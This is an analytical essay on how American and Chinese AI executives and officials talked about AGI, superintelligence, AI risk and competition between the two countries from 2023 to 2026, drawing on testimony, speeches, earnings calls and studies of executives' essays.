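Alexandr Wang, who headed Scale AI, was blunter. His company prepares training data for AI developers and had contracts with the Pentagon. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A QR code linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Later that year, Wang moved to Meta to lead its superintelligence work.

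In March 2025, OpenAI submitted proposals for the White House's national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to the publication Transformer, invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more use of AI in government, and looser copyright limits on training data. It wanted American AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The copyright request is the most revealing, because OpenAI was fighting newspapers and authors in court over its training data and would have wanted looser limits even if China had no AI industry.

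The people who talked about a race disagreed about what winning it would mean. Amodei thought that whoever first built very powerful AI could gain lasting military and economic dominance, so he concluded that China must not get the chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China can make sense under that definition, and Nvidia called export controls misguided. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". So talk of competition and talk of AGI often came from different people, and someone who mentioned a "race" in 2025 might have meant a competition for market share.

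### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first Senate testimony. The table compares what he told senators each time.

| | May 2023, Judiciary subcommittee | May 2025, Commerce Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The industry could cause "significant harm to the world", though he said so only under pressure | Extinction hardly came up; he talked mostly about a technology that could be bigger than the internet |
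| Rival | No country in particular; the US should act first and then seek global rules | China, which he thought was not far behind |
| Remedy | A federal agency to license the most capable models, and an international body like the one for nuclear energy | Data centres, power and one light federal framework in place of many state laws |

Altman's position on regulation changed most. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to the race with China if America required developers to get government approval in advance, as he said Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous", although the licence he had proposed in 2023 was a form of advance approval.

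Some of the contrast comes from the setting. Richard Blumenthal had opened the 2023 hearing with worries about harm, whereas Cruz called his hearing "Winning the AI Race" and asked a loaded question. Altman could also have distinguished a narrow American licence from the European system. But he didn't mention his old proposal, though he was free to, and he told Cruz's committee that some guardrails were necessary without saying which. The two hearings differ less on danger than the table might suggest, since Altman had been reluctant to name his worst fear in 2023 as well.

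Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified alongside him. Smith told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, which is close to Sacks's definition.

### Two studies of the executives' texts

It is easy to pick quotations that show a change of tone, so it helps that two researchers have compared executives' texts more systematically.

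In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He began with 19 American executives and investors, collected 32 of their essays, articles and book chapters, and kept 14, two each by the seven who had written most. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman (by then at Microsoft) and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

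He labelled individual sentences in each text. A sentence that presented technology as the engine of progress, for instance, counted as pro-technology with a weight of two, and a sentence that overvalued efficiency counted with a weight of one. Admitting a risk or proposing a solution outside technology counted on the other side. He then adjusted for length and calculated two numbers:

- adherence = pro score − anti score
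- balance = the smaller of the two scores ÷ their sum

His example is a 2,000-word text with six sentences of the first kind and four of the second, or three and two per 1,000 words. It scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the writer's replies to critics add two more, the pro score is 10. With an anti score of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0.5 would mean that the two sides were equal, and 0 would mean that the writer gave only one.

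Five of the seven writers scored higher on adherence in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Altman went from moderately pro-technology in his July 2024 article to extremely so in *The Intelligence Age* two months later. But the most critical texts were also recent, including Amodei's remarks at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Pérez-Urbina therefore describes polarisation after ChatGPT, with a general drift towards enthusiasm.

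The drift is believable, but the evidence for polarisation is weak. Ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT's release, so most of the extreme ones would probably be recent even if nothing had changed. Pérez-Urbina names six texts as the most extreme, four enthusiastic and two critical. If these were scattered at random among the 14, all six would fall in the later ten about 7% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Both became much more enthusiastic, but two people are too few to establish a trend. Pérez-Urbina also warns that a writer's scores can differ between texts because the audiences differ. Altman, for example, wrote one of his texts for a newspaper's opinion page and the other for his own website.

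The scores also measure faith in technology, not fear of extinction or hostility to China. The study leaves out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because neither had published a long enough text.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) read *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* closely, without using scores, and found four moves that he thinks they share.

- The writer distances himself from prophets and hype, then makes enormous predictions anyway. Amodei complained about leaders who talk like prophets, and went on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
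- The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman put an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if no company had chosen to build it.
- The writer admits a risk and immediately folds it into the optimistic story.
- The writer makes the AI companies look essential to a good future without describing them as businesses.

Altman and Amodei compete with each other, run different kinds of company and write very differently. Barkett concludes that the similarity probably arises because both lead firms that say they are building something world-changing and want the public to trust them with it.

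The evidence for the first move is stronger for Amodei than for Altman. Amodei spent a whole section distancing himself from hype, but for Altman, Barkett relies on one passage admitting that the future "will not be an entirely positive story", which is really an example of the third move. Three shared moves would still be interesting, but the bigger problem is that both essays date from the same few weeks and belong to the same genre. Comparing them therefore can't show whether anything changed, or whether a shared position explains their similarity better than imitation does.

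Zuckerberg's essay is a useful test because it appeared later and Barkett didn't study it. Zuckerberg said outright that Meta had the money and expertise to build the infrastructure, and he criticised his competitors. He didn't use the fourth move. This fits Barkett's narrower claim, which covers only companies that present themselves as especially concerned with safety.

### Amodei and Musk went on warning

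Even as American leaders' talk became more optimistic, Amodei continued to warn about AI's dangers. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he told an audience in Washington that AI models acting on their own could threaten "all of humanity". He said developers grow these systems more than they build them, so nobody can safely assume that the systems will do what their designers want. He also expected AI to become better than almost all humans at almost everything.

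In the same conversation he called export controls on chips the most important national security policy the United States had. He wanted more power plants so the country could stay ahead of China. He also wanted the government's help against Chinese spies, because some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code.

Amodei had to explain why the export controls still mattered after DeepSeek had built a strong model with relatively few chips. He argued that the cost of reaching any given level of AI falls by about a factor of four each year, and that DeepSeek's model fit this trend. If a decent model that used to cost $1 billion now costs $10 million, then $1 billion buys a far more capable one, and it becomes more important to keep a rival from spending that much. The argument works if more chips always produce a better model, which was Amodei's view of AI progress in general. It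 also suited Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

He supported talks with China but didn't expect much from them. He thought American and allied companies could accept legal restraints together, but that two rival states were unlikely to slow down when the prize was so large. He believed a narrow agreement was possible on AI that acts against human interests, similar to past agreements on nuclear safety, and that strong evidence of imminent danger might make broader agreements possible.

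Amodei's position is consistent but uncomfortable. He told an interviewer around the same time that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risked losing control and building too slowly risked letting authoritarian countries win. A lead over China reduces the risk of losing control only if whoever holds it uses some of it to slow down and do safety work. Amodei didn't tell the Council how large a lead would be enough, or who would decide to use it that way.

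Musk also kept warning about AI. In February 2025 he put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, and expected AI smarter than all humans combined by about 2029 or 2030. He was then cutting government spending for the Trump administration, while his company xAI was expanding one of the largest AI data centres in the world. The warnings did not visibly slow xAI's expansion, but they show that an executive close to the new government could still talk about extinction.

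Hassabis took a middle position. He said that month that the people leading AI had "probably too much" responsibility, and he had earlier proposed international institutions to monitor the technology. Altman changed the most between 2023 and 2025, and because he was also the best known, people have often treated his change as typical of all the leaders.

### What came first

Transformer explains talk of a race with China mainly as lobbying. Altman was already using the argument on officials in 2017. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website, paid for by Andreessen's firm, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Transformer's article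 argues against the race story and relies more on public statements and reporting than on companies' internal records. It shows very well what the companies asked for, but it is harder to tell whether they believed what they said about China. Amodei probably did, since he asked for limits on chip sales that would cost American firms money.

The shift began before the change of government, since Altman's newspaper article and both 2024 essays appeared before the November election. He may have expected a change in policy, because the Republicans had promised that July to repeal Joe Biden's order on AI safety. But Biden's officials were also preoccupied with China, so the subject would have appealed to either party. The election better explains the new remedy. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office and announced a $500 billion data centre project with OpenAI the next day. Less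 than four months later, Altman told the Senate that requiring approval in advance would be disastrous.

Investors are a more likely audience for the abundance essays. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI was reportedly close to raising around $6 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion. Axios noted that the fundraising gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become. In February 2025, he wrote in *Three Observations* that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. That September, he suggested in *Abundant Intelligence* (Altman, 2025) that access to AI might one day be a human right, and in the same post described OpenAI's plans for more infrastructure.

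But OpenAI also needed money in January 2023, when Altman gave his "lights-out" warning and the company took a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, so needing capital doesn't force leaders to sound optimistic. The sums had since grown, though, and data centres on this scale required money from people who had never thought about AI risk and might not want to hear about it.

DeepSeek's R1 explains the least of this change, because it was released on 20 January 2025, months after the 2024 texts and only a day before Wang's advertisement. It did give people who already believed in the race evidence to cite. Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, and OpenAI told the White House in March that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing. Amodei had already supported chip controls for several years, but he said it worried him to see a Chinese company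 match American engineering for the first time.

Pérez-Urbina suggests that a backlash was another cause. Of the 19 people on his list, 18 had not signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he thinks safety talk was so dominant that spring that it provoked many of them into dismissing it. This explanation fits Andreessen, who began attacking AI pessimists within months, but not Altman, who did much of the safety talk himself.

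Altman may also have changed his mind. In June 2025 he wrote that the approach to superintelligence had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". By then hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT without disaster. That October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said he was more worried that AI would persuade people of things by accident than that it would set out to take over. If he meant it, his view of the danger had changed as well as his tone. But both remarks came long after *The Intelligence Age*, so they can't show what he believed when he wrote it.

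The companies' own explanation is that somebody will build this technology anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that on a podcast in July 2025, the comedian Theo Von asked Altman whether things should slow down. Altman described an intense race and said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, perhaps someone who cared less about the consequences. He may well be sincere, and this is a reason to keep building, but it doesn't explain why he stopped asking for licences, because licensing every American lab would have slowed his domestic competitors too. To justify that change, he needed to point to a competitor the Senate couldn't regulate, such as China, which he and Cruz had both talked about in May 2025.

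## 2025: Chinese companies declare AGI and superintelligence goals

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, first shown the previous September. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model, largely by giving it mathematics and coding problems and rewarding answers that a program could confirm were correct. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 18% in a sell-off that, according to Asia Society (2025), wiped about $1 trillion off the stock market.

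R1 surprised people in China too. ChinaTalk noted that China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. On 26 January, the investment firm Shixiang gathered dozens of researchers and investors to work out what had happened. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* summarizes their discussion. The participants estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, rather than the two years many people had assumed. They concluded that "vision matters more than technology", and thought DeepSeek had succeeded because Liang Wenfeng cared more about advancing intelligence than about revenue.

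But they estimated that a company following another's path needs only about a tenth of the pioneer's computing power, and they thought Chinese labs were still mostly reproducing solutions that Americans had found first.

Wu Chenglin's start-up, DeepWisdom, nearly shut down three times before DeepSeek released R1, and raised $30 million in the year after. "It gave a lot of people confidence," he told AFP in The Star's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). Founders who wanted to put research before products could now cite DeepSeek as an example.

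Stating grand ambitions also became politically safer. On the day of the release, Liang went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, to discuss the premier's annual report. He was the only attendee from a company that builds large language models, according to Geopolitechs. On 17 February Xi Jinping met a group of private entrepreneurs that included Jack Ma, who had dropped out of public view after criticising regulators in 2020.

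The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China's leaders tend to loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's R1 restored their confidence, so by this argument it should have made bold talk about AGI riskier. But the economy was weak in 2025 and the leaders still needed companies to invest and hire, which may be why executives felt able to speak. Officials who were proud of DeepSeek did not necessarily want AGI.

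### ByteDance and Alibaba name their goals

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a research programme called Seed Edge on 23 January, three days after R1's release. Its recruitment notice, *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), offers researchers a relaxed environment, dedicated computing power for five areas of research, and more time before anyone judges their results. The stated aim is "breakthroughs in general intelligence", which the Chinese outlet LatePost reported as AGI. ByteDance had until then concentrated on building models quickly and cheaply, according to TechNode (2025), and its founder, Zhang Yiming, took a personal interest in the new work. At a staff meeting in February, the company named "exploring the upper limits of intelligence" as one of its three AI goals for the year, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*.

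Alibaba declared its AGI goal on 20 February, in a call with financial analysts. Eddie Wu opened with prepared remarks that covered three areas for investment but didn't mention AGI. When a Citigroup analyst asked how the spending would affect profits, Wu answered through an interpreter that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to the transcript in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

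Wu said Alibaba should keep extending what AI models can do, because researchers' earlier advances had made today's uses, such as search and writing, possible. He also gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, which he defined as AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities. Pay for mental and physical work makes up about half of the world's GDP, he said, so AGI could influence or even replace half of the world economy. He presented this to investors as a description of the market, whereas an American executive telling senators the same thing would have faced questions about unemployment.

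Another analyst, from JPMorgan, asked how companies would make money from AI if DeepSeek gave good models away. Wu replied that the clearest way was Alibaba's cloud business, which rents out the computing power that every model needs, public or private. If AI is the new electricity, he said, Alibaba's cloud is the power grid. Alibaba therefore expected to profit from AGI even if another company built it.

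Alibaba repeated the goal in its summary of the call, describing AGI as Wu's "primary objective" for the company (Alibaba, 2025). Four days later, it said it would spend more than $50 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years (Fortune, *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment*, 2025).

### Wu's road map to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Wu spoke for 23 minutes at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou, in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". In February he had presented AGI as a goal. In this speech he called it a "certain event" (确定性事件) and only a starting point, with superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate aim, according to the Chinese reporter Li (2025) in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*.

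Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* contains the fullest English text of the speech. Wu divided the road to superintelligence into three stages.

1. **Learning from humans.** People spent decades putting their knowledge on the internet. Models trained on that text learned to converse and to reason in several steps, and by 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
2. **Assisting humans.** A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into tasks and carries them out with software and other tools. Wu placed the industry here in 2025. He thought better coding mattered most at this stage, because an AI that can write any program it needs can take on much longer jobs.
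3. **Surpassing humans.** The AI improves itself until it is more intelligent than people.

The third stage depends on two breakthroughs. The first is access to raw data from the physical world, because what people have written down gives a model only second-hand summaries. Wu gave the example of a car company whose managers use customer surveys and meetings to plan next year's car. An AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better one. The second breakthrough is self-learning, in which models would build their own training systems, improve their own designs and adjust themselves after every interaction. Wu expected this recursive self-improvement to produce an early form of superintelligence.

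It isn't clear where AGI belongs on this road. In September, Wu described better coding as a necessary step towards AGI, so AGI had evidently not arrived. By 7 November, at a conference in Wuzhen, he was using AGI as the name of the second stage and said the industry was entering it, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). Either AGI had come much closer in six weeks, or Wu was now using the term for something more modest, such as an AI that can use tools. An American could have taken his statement to mean that AGI had arrived, while a Chinese engineer took it to mean that AI agents had.

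The second half of the speech was about Alibaba's business. Wu compared large models to operating systems, with plain language as the programming language and AI agents as the software. Robin Li had used the same comparison to argue for applications over models, but Wu drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought models would "consume software" because people would describe the program they wanted, and that the value would lie in owning the operating system and the computer it runs on. He wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become the Android of AI, free for anyone to build on. He expected only five or six cloud companies worldwide to be big enough to run such systems.

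To become one of the five or six, Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, or around $17 billion a year. The plan dated from February, and the only new part was a promise of additional spending. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk pointed out that the largest American cloud companies were spending far more.

Wu also expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% more each year. In the same speech, he said the amount of text AI models process was doubling every two to three months, which would multiply it at least sixteenfold in a year. More efficient chips and models could account for some of the difference, but the planned expansion is far more modest than his forecast of superintelligence, and would suit a fast-growing cloud company whether or not superintelligence arrived.

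### American abundance without the warnings

Much of the speech resembled Sam Altman's essays. Wu described an "Intelligence Revolution" following the Industrial and Information Revolutions, much as Altman had announced an Intelligence Age. Wu promised new medicines, new materials, clean energy, solutions to climate change and interstellar travel. He said AI would be a commodity that flowed like electricity, and spoke of crossing a "singularity" after which progress would speed up beyond imagination.

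But he left out the disclaimers about hype and the brief admissions of risk that Barkett had found in the American essays. He was also openly selling something, which makes him more like Mark Zuckerberg.

In Geopolitechs' full text of the speech, Wu doesn't mention safety, regulation or unemployment, or the possibility of AI harming people, escaping control or helping criminals. He comes closest towards the end, when he asks how people will live alongside an intelligence greater than their own. His answer begins "We are optimistic about the future", and he then talks about programmers who give an instruction in the evening and find a working system in the morning. The condensed version of the speech that circulated widely in English leaves out the question. Wu mentions privacy only as a shortcoming of the way companies deliver AI to customers.

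The omission is most striking in the third stage, in which an AI redesigns itself without human help. Wu described this as a milestone, but it is what people who worry about losing control of AI fear most. Altman, by contrast, had said that alignment had to come first. Wu also promised both open models and superintelligence, but he did not address whether anyone should be able to download a superintelligence. Zuckerberg had already grown more careful about open models.

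For this reason, NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* is only half right to suggest that Amodei or Elon Musk could have given Wu's speech. It says both sell a technological utopia and largely avoid the darker questions, but both had talked publicly that year about AI threatening all of humanity.

Wu also named no rival country and never mentioned a race, though both were common in American talk about AGI. He had little to gain from sounding patriotic, because he was speaking to software developers and customers, some of them abroad, and Alibaba had just announced its first data centres in France, Brazil and the Netherlands.

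Wu may have been concerned about danger even though his speech at a sales conference didn't show it. Alibaba had signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments the previous December. Its co-founder Jack Ma was more cautious in April, saying he wanted AI to serve people and not to rule over them, according to Ding (2025), in *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*. At the Wuzhen conference in November, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effects on society, mainly because it would take people's jobs. So Wu could have talked publicly about harm, as Chen did, but chose not to.

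### Did Wu believe it?

The speech surprised the writer Afra Wang, who was watching it and who publishes as Afra. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra (2025) describes a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology use the term AGI constantly but don't believe in it. Afra writes that people in Silicon Valley talk about technology as a force with a direction of its own, while Chinese founders treat it as an instrument and their companies' slogans are about "empowering thousands of industries". Afra therefore saw Wu's speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. The speech was also unusual for Wu, who spoke in public so rarely that people called him the most mysterious of Alibaba's eighteen founders.

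The faith gap is a generalisation from conversations and travel, and Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had been exceptions to it since 2023. But Afra's observations suggest that Wu's speech hadn't closed it. During five weeks in China that August and September, Afra saw household goods marketed as AI, including ordinary-looking air conditioners with a "DeepSeek AI" label and a "smart mirror" that checked whether people had put on their sunscreen evenly. A professor at a research institute in Shanghai's vast and half-empty "AI Town" dismissed the project as "just real estate".

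Schneider republished the essay, credited to Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, and added an introduction. He thought Wu sounded sincere, but that the best explanation for Alibaba's new story was the jump in its share price, which followed growth in its cloud business and the repeated spending plan. Investors around the world were rewarding companies that stood to gain if AI became enormously powerful, so Alibaba's managers had a strong reason to present theirs as one. Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, told NBC News that Wu's vision of superintelligence was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the goal grandiose and added that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

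February's earnings call supports them. Wu brought up AGI when an analyst asked him to justify a large expense, and he told the next analyst that the money was in cloud computing. But the share price is poor evidence of how much investors valued the talk of AGI and superintelligence. Alibaba's shares rose as much as 11% in New York on the day of the call (Fortune, 2025), and the company had also just beaten revenue forecasts. In September, it announced a larger Qwen model, a partnership with Nvidia and new data centres alongside the speech.

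Commercial interest also explains why Wu said something ambitious better than it explains why he chose superintelligence in particular. He could have sold plenty of computing power by predicting that every company would soon use AI agents. Talking about superintelligence does help a cloud company in one way, because it makes any amount of spending look reasonable. That would appeal to an executive whether or not he believed in superintelligence, so we can't infer from the motive whether Wu did.

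### The government's "AI Plus" plan

A month before the speech, on 26 August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, a plan to use AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Officials wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Sheehan's analysis, which Afra quotes in a footnote, found that the policy "doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes" and puts little emphasis on the most advanced models. The policy's aim was to use roughly the AI already available for the Party's economic, social and political goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, went further, arguing in The Wire China that China "is not presently racing towards AGI".

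Helen Toner of CSET told NBC News that it was wrong to describe China as interested only in applications, because some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long wanted AGI. She added that the interest came mainly from smaller companies such as DeepSeek, which is why Alibaba's speech was news.

Toner's and Sheehan's views are largely compatible. The State Council was telling ministries and local governments how to use AI, so it had no need to set goals for laboratories, and an instruction to pursue AGI would be little use to a factory manager. Wu's second stage, in which AI agents spread through logistics, manufacturing and medicine, would also achieve most of AI Plus's goals. He could promise superintelligence without departing from government policy because the next several years of his road map looked much like the official one.

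The policy does count against the stronger claim that Alibaba was announcing a Chinese national project to build superintelligence. If China's leaders had adopted that goal by August 2025, they would probably have stated it in a plan on this scale.

### Ren Zhengfei and Robin Li hold out

In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a group of student programmers and their coaches that Americans were pursuing AGI and superintelligence to explore what human beings are and what society might become. He said China was more concerned with using AI to get practical things done. He expected Huawei to spend the next three to five years working out how to apply large models in industry, agriculture and science. His forecast also favored his own company, which already sold AI systems to coal mines and ports.

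Robin Li, too, continued to emphasize applications. In April 2025 he told developers in Wuhan that chips and models were worthless without them. He also complained that DeepSeek's model handled only text, made things up too often, and was slower and more expensive than other Chinese models. That November he argued that in a healthy AI industry, most of the value should come from applications, less from models, and the least from chips.

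R1 changed Li's view of how to release models, but not of what to build them for. He had long insisted that closed models were better than open ones. Within a month of R1's release, however, Baidu promised to publish its next Ernie models, and it did so at the end of June.

Baidu's example also suggests that share prices alone don't explain why executives talked about superintelligence. Like Alibaba, Baidu was a listed company with large models, a cloud business and its own AI chips, and it had reason to want a higher share price. If those incentives were enough, Li would have talked about superintelligence too. Alibaba was a much bigger cloud company and had more to gain, but the difference between Wu and Li probably also reflects what each man expected to happen.

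### How much R1 caused

Liang had announced AGI as DeepSeek's goal in 2023, so R1 can't have been the reason for it. He mostly kept out of public view and didn't use his new fame to argue for the goal, so other executives had to draw their own conclusions from what DeepSeek had built.

ByteDance's programme was probably under way already, since three days is very little time to choose five fields of research and set aside computing power for them. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* mentions rumours of a new ByteDance research institute in the second half of 2024. The company confirmed at the time that it had long-term plans for more research on large models. R1 may have affected when ByteDance announced Seed Edge and how much attention the announcement received.

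Alibaba's change of direction also began before R1's public release. At the September 2024 Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Wu talked about AI "taking over the digital world", according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Alibaba's capital spending nearly doubled to about 31 billion yuan in the last three months of 2024.

R1 did give Alibaba more reason to keep spending. Wu told analysts that demand for running AI models, as opposed to training them, had exploded since the Chinese New Year at the end of January, and that it made up 60% to 70% of new demand. Much of China was trying DeepSeek in those weeks. Wu already wanted to build data centres, and now he had customers waiting for them, investors who believed a Chinese lab could compete, and a government that was inviting AI founders to meetings. If he had called AGI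 Alibaba's first and foremost goal in October 2024, he would have found it harder to be taken seriously.

R1 gave some small companies without Alibaba's money a reason to stop pursuing AGI, since they could now use a strong model for free. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped training the largest models and began selling services built on DeepSeek's models to businesses. Another start-up, Baichuan, concentrated on medicine.

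The case for R1 as a cause is weakest for Wu's September speech. In the eight months between R1's release and the speech, Altman and Zuckerberg had published their own visions of superintelligence, and Wu's promises resemble theirs much more than anything Liang had said. DeepSeek made it easier for a Chinese executive to claim that his company could reach the frontier, but Wu seems to have borrowed his description of what lay beyond it from American executives.

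## Late 2025 to November 2026: Chinese labs describe their own route to AGI

In his September 2025 speech, Eddie Wu said an AI would need raw data from the physical world before it could improve itself. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found similar ideas among many Chinese founders and scientists. She concluded in 2026 that Americans and Chinese often mean different things by AGI and expect to reach it through different kinds of self-improvement.

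### Two theories of self-improvement

In the American account, recursive self-improvement happens in software, as each model takes over more of the programming and research that go into the next. In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought that within six to twelve months AI could do most or all of what software engineers do. Sam Altman was aiming for AI that could build its own next generation by 2028. If this theory is right, whoever starts this process first may gain a permanent lead, and China's strength in robots and free models won't help it much.

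In the account Qian found most often in China, a model also has to act in the physical world and learn from what happens, as a robot might when clearing a table. Zhang Peng of Zhipu described this as a closed loop.

1. **Build a brain.** The model understands images as well as language, and it contains a "world model", which predicts the consequences of an action. It sees a full glass and predicts that tilting the glass will spill the water.
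2. **Give the brain hands and feet.** The robot picks up the glass and carries it to the sink.
3. **Learn from the result.** The water spills or it doesn't. The outcome goes back to the model as a reward or a penalty, the model adjusts itself, and the robot tries again.

Qian expects the Chinese loop to close far more slowly than the American one, because a computer can test thousands of pieces of code at once, while a robot has to wait for physical events such as water spilling.

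Several of China's best-known scientists hold some version of this view. Andrew Yao thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world, although he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to pass through three stages: models that talk with people, agents that act in the virtual world, and robots that act in the real one.

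The companies match this description less closely than the professors do. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots. MiniMax emphasises models that combine text, images and sound, while ByteDance and Tencent have focused more on world models. Alibaba comes closest, since Wu described a similar loop and the company has released a "brain" for robots. Even Zhipu treats coding agents as central and has only started to invest in physical AI, so its chief executive's loop only partly describes the company. Qian acknowledges that the Chinese labs don't agree on a single path. Her stronger finding is that they rarely present coding as enough on its own to reach AGI.

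### Scarce chips and plentiful factories

One of Qian's two explanations for the difference is the shortage of chips. If AGI comes from automating AI research, computing power is the bottleneck and Chinese labs start well behind. They therefore have a reason to prefer a theory in which chips matter less in the near term and AGI takes long enough for China's chip supply to improve.

The other is manufacturing. China can build robots in large numbers and has plenty of factories to try them in. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, with people controlling some of the robots remotely, to collect data that isn't available online. If AGI requires this kind of data, China could overtake the United States without matching its data centres.

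Qian suspects that the shortage, the government's demand for practical uses and sincere belief in the theory developed together, so she doesn't think the theory is just an excuse. She applies the same reasoning to Americans, who have many chips and fewer factories and believe in a route that needs chips.

This is plausible for the scientists, but Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades before the export controls, so the chip shortage can't explain where his ideas came from. It may explain why more people took them up. If the explanation is right, labs short of chips should also be the keenest on robots, but in 2026 DeepSeek and Zhipu, which both complained about their computing power, moved the other way.

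### Self-improvement under other names

Qian warns that Chinese labs may do much the same work as American ones without calling it recursive self-improvement. She gives two cases.

In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days on its own. The researchers presented the work in terms of agents and the government's AI Plus targets. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Other Chinese companies generally saw MiniMax as a commercial business with no ambition to build AGI, and MiniMax said little about where the automation might lead beyond a remark about "infinite agent scaling".

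She doesn't accuse either of hiding anything. Automating programming saves a company money whatever it believes about AGI, so its managers don't need to announce a theory.

Qian writes that by most technical readings both were trying to do recursive self-improvement. That fairly describes the direction of their work, but neither case meets her own definition, in which the AI improves itself without human help. MiniMax's 80% figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. A count of new designs is also hard to interpret, because a design that works in a small test may not improve a full-sized model. The institute called its method a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), a term an analyst would miss by searching only for the standard translation of recursive self-improvement.

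Chinese developers were also talking more openly about AGI. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo said developers could already see a practical path to it, and that her audience included senior policymakers.

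### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

That same month, the 15th Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI in a single clause. It encouraged work on multimodal AI, AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many agents work together, and then called on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI.

The clause uses the cautious verb "explore" and sets no date or target. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Poe Zhao, whom Qian cites, points out that the government's AI agenda for 2026 still put concrete deployment targets ahead of general ambitions. Officials who support embodied AI probably want machines to make up for a shrinking workforce. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" is internet slang for fully convinced.

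Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result or accident into a story about whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at the evidence without a conclusion about AGI in mind. He said they care about AI more than any other technology, but value it because it can help a huge number of industries.

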